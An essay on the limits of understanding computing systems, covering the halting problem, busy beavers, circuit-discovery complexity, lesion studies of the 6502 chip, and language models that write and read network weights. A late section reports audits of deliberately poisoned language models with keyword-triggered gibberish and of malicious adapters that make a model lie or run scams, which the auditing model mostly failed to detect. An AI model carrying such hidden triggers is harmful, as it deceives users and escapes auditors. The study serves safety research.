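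The proof needs a program to be both something that acts and a text that another program can read. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 240 Cristopher Moore* (2026), Moore, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that feeding something to itself would have made no sense to mathematicians before about 1936, who could square 7 but couldn't apply squaring to squaring. He also says such proofs are rare. Anyone trying to show that a problem is hard normally has to worry that there is a clever method nobody has thought of yet, but this proof rules out all such methods at once.

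In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about stopping to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "computes factorials". He proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program text, whether the program has that property, a result now called Rice's theorem. The proof turns a checker for factorials into a halting checker. To find out whether some program P stops on some input, we can write a wrapper that runs P on that input, throws away the result, and then computes the factorial of a number the user supplies. The wrapper computes factorials if P stops, and otherwise never reaches that step. A correct verdict on the wrapper would therefore settle whether P stops, which no checker can do for every P. With small changes the same method works for any other property of this kind, but not for properties of the text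 itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about a single method that has to be right about every program. They don't show that any particular program is unknowable. We can tell that the factorial program stops, because i falls by 1 on each pass and the program ends when i reaches 1. The theorems also don't apply to a checker that may print "don't know", and such a checker can be very useful if it seldom gives that answer. Programmers can also write only programs that are easy to check. If they allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins, every program they write will stop.

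The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it runs without outside input or randomness and hasn't stopped after 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle of states forever. So one could always find out whether such a machine will stop by running it long enough. But with only 100 bits, this could take about 10^30 steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

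Neural networks mostly face this second obstacle. An image classifier always stops, because the numbers pass through its layers only once. Trying every picture would in principle show whether any of them makes it print "wolf", but there are 2^100 black-and-white pictures even at ten by ten dots. A language model is closer to Turing's machines when other software runs it repeatedly and lets it write notes for later runs, since that loop may never end.

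### Ten copies and a counter

The number of possibilities grows especially fast when several copies of a program run at once. Suppose two copies of a program share a counter that starts at 0, and each is supposed to raise it by 1. Each copy does this in three steps: it loads the counter's value into a private register, adds 1 there, and stores the result back in the counter. The steps of the two copies can mix, for example like this:

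| Step | Copy A holds | Copy B holds | Shared counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 |
| A loads | 0 | – | 0 |
| B loads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A adds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A stores | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B adds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B stores | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both copies have finished, yet the counter shows 1. There are 20 ways to interleave the six steps, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six positions belong to A. The counter reaches 2 only in the two orders where one copy finishes before the other begins, and the other 18 lose an update.

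With ten copies, the thirty steps could be arranged in 30! ways, but each copy's three steps must stay in sequence, which leaves 30!/(3!)^10, or about 4.4 × 10^24, orderings. A computer that listed a billion a second would need about 140 million years to list them all. The counter reaches 10 only when each copy finishes before the next one starts, which can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, or roughly one ordering in 10^18. On a real computer, the orderings are not equally likely. A copy usually gets through its three instructions without interruption, so the program may pass thousands of tests and then lose an update in use.

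There are fewer states than orderings, because many orderings pass through the same states, but the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of copies. Each copy can be at any of four places in its text, so ten copies have about a million combinations of places and a hundred have about 10^60, not counting the numbers they hold. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

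The standard repair is a lock, which only one copy can hold at a time. Each copy now takes the lock, loads, adds, stores and releases the lock, and a copy that finds the lock taken has to wait. To prove that this version never loses an update, one can use an invariant with three parts:

- At most one copy is between taking the lock and releasing it, and the lock is free when no copy is.
- The counter equals the number of copies that have stored.
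- If a copy has loaded but not yet stored, its private number equals the counter before it adds and is one higher afterwards.

All three hold at the start, when the lock is free and the counter is 0. A copy can take the lock only when it is free, so two copies can never hold it at once. The copy that holds the lock loads the counter's present value and adds 1. No other copy can change the counter in the meantime, because it would need the lock to do so. Storing the result therefore raises the counter by exactly 1, and the number of copies that have stored also goes up by 1. Releasing the lock changes neither number. When every copy has finished, the counter equals the number of copies.

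The argument doesn't depend on the number of copies, so the proof covers all the states of any number of copies without listing them. As with Nim, a huge number of possibilities doesn't rule out a shortcut. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of a road map. If a road joins every pair of towns, the number of possible routes between two of them grows exponentially with the number of towns, but Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of towns.

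The proof depends on what counts as a step. If a copy checks that the lock is free in one step and marks it as taken in the next, two copies can both find it free, and the lock fails in the same way as the original counter. The invariant also doesn't guarantee that every copy finishes. If one crashes while it holds the lock, the rest wait forever, although no update is lost. Even when an engineer can guarantee the final total, they can't predict which copy will go third.

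### Busy beavers

A programmer put the lock there to make the proof possible, and nobody has done the same for a brain or a trained network. The busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, provides millions of programs that nobody designed, so we can look for invariants in those too.

The programs are Turing machines, which move along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. This is the complete rule table of one of them:

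| Row | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, use row B | write 1, go left, use row C |
| B | write 1, go right, use row C | write 1, go right, use row B |
| C | write 1, go right, use row D | write 0, go left, use row E |
| D | write 1, go left, use row A | write 1, go left, use row D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, use row A |

Mathematicians call this a five-state machine because its table has five rows. (In the usual, fuller sense, a state would also include the tape and the machine's position on it.) If it starts in row A on a blank tape (all zeros), it stops after 47,176,870 steps. S(5) is the largest number of steps that any five-state machine can take from a blank tape and still stop. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for S(n) steps, because a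 machine still running after that would never stop.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in the table in 1989, and nobody found one that beat it. Proving that it held the record required showing that every five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps would run forever. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. In 2020, Byrnes listed the five-state case as unknown in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He took this as a sign that simple parts can produce patterns that may have no explanation beyond a simulation.

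An online group, most of whose members had no academic post, worked on the problem for two years until a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in the spring of 2024 (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). The proof is written in Coq, software that checks every step of a formal argument. The group reduced nearly 17 trillion possible rule tables to 181,385,789 by skipping tables that differ from others only in the names of rows or in rules the machine never uses. The machines that stop were easy to identify, since a computer can run them until they do. For the others, the group wrote "deciders", programs that each recognize some family of machines that never stop.

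Almost all the deciders look for an invariant, a set of states that includes the starting state, contains no state in which the machine stops, and is closed, meaning that no step leads out of it. The set may include states the machine never visits, so a decider can prove that the machine never stops without working out exactly which states it visits. Every decider failed on thirteen machines, which needed their own proofs. One of them settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

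So people found invariants for nearly all of these machines, though nobody had written the machines to be readable. That counts only slightly against the use Byrnes made of the five-state case, because the machines are tiny and each proof answers a single yes-or-no question about one run from a blank tape. Somebody may know for certain that a machine never stops without knowing what patterns it makes.

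The six-state case is still open. It involves about 33 billion machines, and some 1,214 remained unsettled when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. One of these, Antihydra, in effect calculates a sequence that starts at 8. If a number n is even, the next is 3n/2, and if n is odd, the next is (3n − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, and the machine stops only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers arrive about as unpredictably as coin tosses, the chance that it ever stops has over 224 million zeros after the decimal point. But this doesn't prove that the machine runs forever, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for decades.

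Larger machines can encode famous problems. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that stops only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so proving that it runs forever would prove Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, and Gödel's work implies that nobody can determine S(748) from those axioms unless they are inconsistent. People can explain these machines well and still be unable to predict them. Someone who knows that the 25-state machine tests Goldbach's conjecture understands it far better than someone who has memorized its rule table, but neither can say whether it will stop.

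### Irreducible systems and coarse descriptions

Proving that a machine never stops does not show what its tape will look like after a million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that for many systems, the only way to find out is to work through the million steps or do an equally long calculation. He called such systems computationally irreducible and suggested that they are why scientists have so much trouble modeling complex phenomena.

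Wolfram's best-known examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that contain 0 or 1 and all change together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight binary digits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Some of them produce patterns that look random, without absorbing any detail from the world. According to Lillicrap and Kording, such detail is what makes trained networks incompressible.

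Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that scientists rarely want to know every cell. Their rule 146 makes a cell 1 if it and both neighbors are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbor is 1. The resulting pattern looks random. But if we divide the row into blocks of three cells and look only at every third tick, we can predict exactly which blocks will be solid, meaning all 1s, with a simple rule. A block will be solid after the next three-tick step exactly when it and the blocks on both sides are solid now. Solid regions therefore shrink by one block at each end per step. We can predict, without running anything, that an isolated run of nine solid blocks will be gone after five steps, or 15 ticks.

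The detail that the simple rule leaves out can still affect individual cells. Two starting rows with the same solid blocks may grow ever more different in their individual cells, yet the simple rule remains correct for both. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for similar descriptions of all 256 rules and found them for 240. They don't know whether the other 16, including Wolfram's rule 30, have no such description or whether a bigger search would find one.

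Their evidence about irreducible systems is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible, and the predictable fact they found about it, which they themselves call trivial, is that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. Rule 146 has a more interesting coarse description, but nobody had proved it irreducible. They can construct a system that is irreducible and has an interesting coarse description by giving every cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows a simple rule, then ignoring the letters, but this amounts to putting two unrelated systems side by side. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the probability of finding some coarse description approaches 1 as the blocks get larger. They have refuted the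 idea that an irreducible system must be unpredictable in every respect, but the coarse description that exists may not be the one anybody needs. In rule 146, for example, the solid blocks soon die out, and from then on the description is all zeros while the cells keep changing.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Many researchers who study trained networks look for a circuit, a small set of units that by itself produces some behavior of the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how much computation this search takes.

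Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Moore told Brain Inspired that if each extra item doubles the work, a computer twice as fast will handle 101 items where the old one handled 100. Faster machines help a great deal when the method is polynomial, meaning that the work grows only as some fixed power of the size, such as its square. For many problems, such as fitting puzzle pieces together into a cube, a solution is easy to check but seems hard to find. The hardest problems of this kind are NP-complete, and a polynomial method for one would give a polynomial method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method. Most experts believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

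The simplest question in the paper is whether a plain layered network, given one input, contains a circuit of at most, say, 50 units, meaning a set that still gives the same output when all the other units are switched off. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn known hard problems into networks, so that anyone who could always find the circuit quickly could solve those problems quickly too. The proof doesn't rest on the number of possible sets, which doesn't by itself make a problem hard, as the road map shows. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

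Finding a circuit that gives the right output for every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches the network on their test inputs but not on others.

Ramaswamy had reached similar conclusions about brains. Ramaswamy considers a neuroscientist who can record every neuron in an animal, switch any set of them on or off, and consult a complete connectome. The neuroscientist has six questions, such as which is the smallest set of neurons that is enough for the animal to recognize a smell. Ramaswamy concludes that, unless P = NP, each question needs exponentially many experiments in the worst case, even with an exact simulation of the animal's nervous system. This slightly overstates the result, because P ≠ NP rules out polynomial methods but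 not methods between polynomial and exponential. The argument also treats a schedule of experiments as an algorithm, so it limits the combined total of experiments and the calculation needed to choose them. A scientist with unlimited time to think might need fewer experiments.

Ramaswamy adds a practical limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Most animals that interest neuroscientists have more neurons than seconds to live. A person has roughly a hundred billion neurons and lives for two or three billion seconds, which is too short for even one experiment per neuron.

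An easier task is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which both papers describe as a set of units that is sufficient for the behavior and contains at least one known unit it can't do without. Repeated halving is enough to find one. Suppose the neurons are arranged in a line, and the behavior occurs when all of them are active but not when none are. The experimenter first activates only the first half of the line. If the behavior occurs, the next test uses a smaller group from the start of the line, and if not, a larger one. Each test halves the gap between the largest group that has failed and the smallest that has worked. The search ends with a group that works but fails without its last neuron. Ramaswamy estimates that about 40 experiments would be enough for a hundred billion neurons.

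The group may contain billions of neurons that contribute nothing. The last neuron is essential only while all the neurons outside the group are silent, since in the intact brain others may take over its function. Disabling a behavior in a complete network requires finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete as well. They suspect that existing software often finds quasi-minimal circuits. One popular method removes components one at a time whenever the behavior barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find a circuit without superfluous parts in every network.

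All these hardness results describe the worst case. Unless P = NP, every quick method fails on some networks, just as every halting checker fails on some program. Those networks can differ between methods, and a network trained on photographs may not be among them. Engineers routinely solve large instances of some NP-complete problems with software that exploits regularities in them, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate the question about a single input into a form that such software accepts. They grant that trained networks could have structure that makes the problem easier, but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise, because existing methods often disagree and their circuits often fail to reproduce the network's behavior. Ramaswamy worries that the hard cases in the proofs are fairly simple-looking circuits that turn a stimulus into a response. Neither observation settles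 how hard real networks are, since current methods could be failing for reasons other than computational hardness.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when people can efficiently obtain explanations of several models working together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated searches for circuits with provable guarantees.

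## Tests on chips and networks whose design is known

Nobody has the design of a brain, so neuroscientists can't check a new method's results against it. Researchers can first try the method on a computer chip or small neural network whose design engineers already know, and see how much of that design it recovers.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a fictional story about a group of neuroscientists who come across a computer and study it. One measures voltages all over the circuit board, others build a camera that shows how much heat each part gives off, and a physiologist pushes an electrode into the processor and finds a spot that responds to certain numbers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and works out which damage ruins the video. The group learns to diagnose broken disk controllers in other machines by comparing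 25 healthy computers with 25 that have the fault, but nobody can explain how a computer works. Brown thinks more measurements wouldn't help, because the group lacks a theory of the mechanism. He invented the findings, so the story illustrates his view more than it supports it.

### Three video games as behaviors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment on a real chip, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced the wiring. This produced a complete map of the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The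 simulator produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

Jonas and Kording treated the wiring map as a connectome, the console as an animal, and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviors. They simulated ten seconds of each game. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play and lacked the joystick hardware, so the games only started up.

They judged each method by whether it led toward the description that engineering students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

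Their first method sorted transistors into types by their connections, in the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. It separated transistors that hold a stored value from those that invert a signal and those that control transfers between the registers and a shared set of wires. These groups are real, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and the grouping doesn't reveal what a register is for. Still, nobody could have built the simulator without the map of connections.

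The lesion study forced one transistor at a time into the on state and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) Some of the 186 are transistors whose loss stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games. It would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors, as somebody used to reading lesion studies might, because a transistor helps to do something simple, such as adding two binary digits. Suppose one of them matters only when a sum is large enough to carry a 1 into the leftmost column. If Donkey Kong's start-up code contains such a sum and the other two games don't perform one before their first frame, the lesion will stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game might need the same transistor, and so might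 a later screen of Pitfall. The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may likewise belong to operations that none of the games had used yet.

Neuroscientists often describe a cell by its tuning curve, which shows how its activity changes with some feature of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching on as the equivalent of a nerve impulse and plotted how often each transistor did so against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning. They display five of these, but the chip's design shows that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

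They then compared 64 transistors with one another during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Nearly all pairs were very weakly correlated, but the transistors did not switch independently. If they had, scrambling the recordings to destroy any coordination would not have changed how often many of them switched together, and it changed this a great deal. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination within groups in real neurons, and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. The transistors produce this combination even though they interact very simply.

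Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip also looked like brain recordings. Its rhythms differed from region to region, and faster rhythms were weaker, in roughly the pattern that some scientists take as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. On the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation, and their frequencies and locations mean little.

Granger causality, a standard method for inferring influence, tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past provides. Jonas and Kording applied it to regions of the chip whose functions they knew. It correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method also indicated communication between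 two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when it ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A neuroscientist with only these results could not tell which of the inferred influences were real.

Finally, they used a dimension-reduction method that describes the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few underlying signals. They chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six matched the ticks of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. The method found these important signals without any help, but Jonas and Kording could recognize them only because they had the list of 25.

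They conclude that the methods reveal a lot of structure but not much about how the chip works. I would put the second point more strongly than the first. If a chip has rhythms, tuned units and weak pairwise correlations, finding these in a brain cannot by itself support any particular theory of how the brain computes.

### The game was in the cartridge

The chip's wiring is the same in all three games. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall only in the contents of the console's memory, which none of the methods examined. Asking which transistors produce Donkey Kong is a little like asking which piano keys produce a particular sonata. Three pieces differ in their scores, even though some keys will be used in only one of them.

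This explains much of what went wrong with the lesions and the tuning curves, which were meant to connect single transistors with the content of a game, but it explains less of the rest. Jonas and Kording wanted an account of the processor, and engineering textbooks give one without mentioning any game. The false arrow inside the decoder is a mistake about the chip itself. The missing arrow in Pitfall is harder to judge, since the game's start-up code may have made little use of that route.

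Jonas and Kording write that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the code the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. They used complete games partly because nobody can load a custom program into an animal. Their experiment therefore leaves open how well the same methods would work with better-chosen tasks. Neuroscientists try to choose such tasks, and they usually vary what the animal sees, so a console starting up with nobody at the joystick is a rather unfavorable test of their methods. Jonas and Kording also say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and the investigator of the hash table likewise did not know what structure to look for.

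The 6502 may be a poor guide to what lesions can show in animals, because its games are stored on a separate cartridge and damage to the chip cannot remove them. Much of what an animal has learned is in its synapses, so damage to its brain can remove a learned skill.

### Sealed layers and gradual learning

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist with a note added in 2026, develops a related objection. Engineers deliberately isolate each layer of a computer from the next, so people who design transistors and people who write games don't think about each other's work. A single transistor is therefore unlikely to have much to do with anything on the screen. But nobody can redesign one layer of a brain while leaving the others alone. Learning changes the connections a little at a time, in response to how well the whole animal is doing, and the essay's author suspects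 that this ties the inside of a brain more closely to its surroundings.

The same methods have worked better on brains than on the chip. Researchers have found cells that respond to one particular actress, erased specific memories in animals, and evoked vivid experiences in patients by stimulating the brain with small currents. Similar methods have also had some success on language models, which, like brains, learn gradually. The erased memories and evoked experiences are stronger evidence than the actress cells, which could be like the chip's transistors that respond to brightness. Coincidence is a less likely explanation when removing or stimulating something has a specific effect that researchers predicted.

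The essay doesn't claim that this is full understanding. Neuroscientists can find internal variables that track the world and can sometimes steer behavior by changing them, but they can't explain an outcome step by step, as one can explain how a key starts an engine. Jonas and Kording were asking for a step-by-step explanation, so the two sides disagree more about what the methods are good for than about the facts.

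### A circuit that evolved on a chip

Gradual adjustment does not by itself make a system readable. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an automated search to improve a circuit in thousands of small steps, and the resulting circuit was not readable. It ran on a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing bits into the chip's memory. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacts within five nanoseconds, and one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

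Thompson's computer began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. For each new generation, it kept the best string and bred 49 more, mostly from the better ones, by combining parents and flipping a few bits. The best string in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts for any input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied the input to the output. After about 4,100, it seemed to work perfectly.

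To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze them at constant values and left them frozen if the circuit still worked as well. This left 32 cells unfrozen. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. He suggests that they influence their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. A perfect wiring map of this circuit would therefore leave out part of how it works.

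The 1,800 bits don't fully determine what the circuit does, either. Heating the chip with a light bulb or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows shifted the frequencies at which its output changed. When Thompson loaded the best string into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another string from the same population was almost perfect there. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

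Later measurements showed that the circuit responds to the length of each pulse in the tone. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, its gates settle and seem to do nothing until the pulse ends. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output is correct for the pulse's length. If the output starts low, the gates hold the same values late in a short pulse as late in a long one, but the output goes high after the short pulse and stays low after the long one. So the gate values cannot be the circuit's whole state. Simulations based on the logic gates never reproduced this behavior.

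This is only one small circuit, and its task gave it almost nothing to represent, whereas a brain or a language model has to deal with a rich environment. It doesn't refute the essay, but gradual adjustment can't be the whole reason researchers find readable parts in brains and networks. Trained networks also avoid Thompson's problem, because they run as software on digital chips designed so that stray electrical effects don't matter. Neuroscientists can't count on this in brains. Jonas and Kording note that some of the chemicals neurons use to signal also spread outside the synapses, where a wiring map would not show them.

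### Networks written from programs

Researchers can also turn a program into a network, so that they know in advance what each part does. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, does this for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It takes a program written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, and translates it into weights (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). Lindner and colleagues built Tracr so that people who study the insides of networks could test their methods on networks whose workings are already known.

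In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could write a network's weights without any such tool. They asked it for a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network has 600 inputs (a 10-by-10 board with six kinds of information about each square), two layers of 32 units, and six outputs for the possible moves. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in one reply, without running any code, and the network scored 517. A network of the same design that learned by trial and error scored 25, though its training was probably poor.

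Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days trying to reproduce these results. They call their findings preliminary. Most rest on one to five runs, and language models from the same families as those being tested wrote most of the code, which nobody has independently reviewed. In three attempts, Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't reproducing a network from its training data, they asked it for networks for a mirrored board and an upside-down board. These networks averaged 515 on both boards, where the network for the ordinary board scored almost nothing.

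The networks that models wrote look very different from one that learned by trial and error.

| | Written by Astra | Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in use | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
| Typical size (median) | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

The Breakout network that Takehi and colleagues published has only 815 nonzero weights, and only six of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. The large weights turn units into switches. Suppose a unit takes the column where the ball will land minus the column where the paddle is, multiplies this difference by a weight, and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.08, a difference of +1 gives 0.52 and a difference of −1 gives 0.48. With a weight of 200, the same differences give practically 1 and 0, so the output shows whether the paddle needs to go right.

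Goworek and colleagues then asked two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate Astra's Breakout network back into a Python program. The models had the weights and the game's rules and source code. They were allowed to analyze the weights with software but not to run the network or simulate the game, and a later check found that they had done neither. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

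A program that just repeated the network's arithmetic would also match it every time, so the explanations matter as much as the score. Both models found that two units track which way the ball is moving, that four predict where it will land after bouncing off the walls, and that the second layer moves the paddle there. Neither found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. These findings agree with the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. The models also produced matching programs without being told what the game was, and they reproduced the mistakes of weaker networks that other models had written.

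These results show that a network's weights can be perfectly readable. In this case, a reader can recover the program because there was a short one to begin with. Goworek and colleagues found further signs of this in older models. Claude Opus 5, released two months before Astra, could devise a strategy before it could translate one into weights. It could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its network scored only 31.

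### Digits without a program

Lillicrap and Kording imagined a language in which a programmer could write an image recognizer without training it. Goworek and colleagues tried something close to this by asking Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing Astra any of the images. The network's first layer detected strokes, loops and patches of ink, and its second compared these with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. Astra's networks identified 49.6% of the digits correctly on average. Guessing would give about 10%, and training the same kind of network on 60,000 images gave 96.7%.

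The networks did well on 0s and 1s but recognized only about a fifth of 9s. Again, Astra didn't seem to be recalling a finished network, since it did equally well when the researchers asked for one that reads sideways digits.

This supports Lillicrap and Kording up to a point. Astra's general knowledge of what digits look like helped, but far less than the images did. However, a very simple method that compares each image with the average 0, the average 1 and so on got 82% right, and a person can easily understand ten average images. So a description short enough for a person can cover most of this task if it draws on the data, and the incompressible detail that Lillicrap and Kording emphasize may account for only the remaining 15 percentage points. Goworek and colleagues also tried only this one task of this kind. Takehi and colleagues report that a model wrote a Go-playing network with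 1.5 million weights, which would more directly challenge what Lillicrap and Kording wrote about Go. Goworek and colleagues report no attempt to reproduce that result.

### Reading networks that learned

Models can also infer something about trained networks from their weights. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of networks that Takehi and colleagues had trained on four simple games. Both models named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, but with shuffled weights neither did better than chance.

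But much of this information is easy to see. Each weight in the first layer belongs to a particular square of the board and a particular kind of object. If that object never appears on that square, training doesn't change the weight, which keeps its small starting value. Coloring each square by the size of its weights therefore gives a map of where the objects were. In Breakout, anyone can see the paddle's row along the bottom.

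Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three other games and asked Astra about each one three times. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra named the game every time and found the nine holes, but it wrongly said that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids the hitting action. In another game, an asteroid falls toward a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movements well but missed that the ship was doing the shooting, and it called the game Frogger all three times. In the third, a shooter stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets. Astra worked this out in one of three attempts, by reasoning that those two actions must do something if the player never moves up or down.

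So Astra could say where things were on the board but usually couldn't say how the game worked. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that could neither run code nor run the network. The model seemed to read weights by combining small pieces of arithmetic with prior expectations, rather than by following information through the network. The paper also describes a test in which Takehi and colleagues asked a model which of two language models was sycophantic, or inclined to flatter its users. It couldn't tell from the weights alone, but it could when it saw the attention patterns, which record how much the network draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. Attention patterns are produced as the network runs, so in this case a record of the run gave the model information it hadn't been able to get from the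 fixed weights.

Being able to change a network is weak evidence of understanding it. Takehi and colleagues report that a model raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Critics cited by Goworek and colleagues say the edit mainly stopped the small model from repeating itself endlessly and didn't improve its mathematics. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights. They conclude that the best models can read small networks and write working game-like controllers, but cannot yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

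Some of this may improve quickly. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests that Astra probably learned these skills from earlier experiments in which people did the same work. If so, it had already learned many of the ideas to look for.

### Audits that missed the trigger

People who want to know whether a language model is safe would like to find hidden behavior without running the model. Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could do this with pairs of small language models, each with 190 million weights. They had poisoned one model in each pair to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read the weights as plain text but could not run any code, and it had to identify the poisoned model.

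When the poison was present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 attempts. When the researchers added it afterwards, Astra was right in 7 of 10, and guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in six. In the second case, the poisoned model was the clean one with a little extra training, so the two had very similar weights.

Astra did not find the keyword in either case. In the first, it noticed that training had changed the weights of some rarely used symbols in one model but not in the other, and it took those symbols for the trigger. They were more likely traces of the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. In the second, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model would stop writing too early.

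Another test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Two harmless adapters made a model talk as if to a child or like a gloomy robot, and two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. Given one of each kind, Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts. Guessing would do this well about 1% of the time if the attempts were independent, but they all used the same four adapters. Astra never worked out what the malicious adapters did. When the malicious adapter made the model misbehave only in response to a keyword, Astra did no better than chance, and in 64 attempts it found neither the keyword nor the behavior.

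An auditor could still use a tool like this to decide which of two models to examine first. It would not show the auditor what to look for. Because it works by comparison, it might also be of little help to an auditor who has a single model and no clean copy to compare it with.

### The missing comparison

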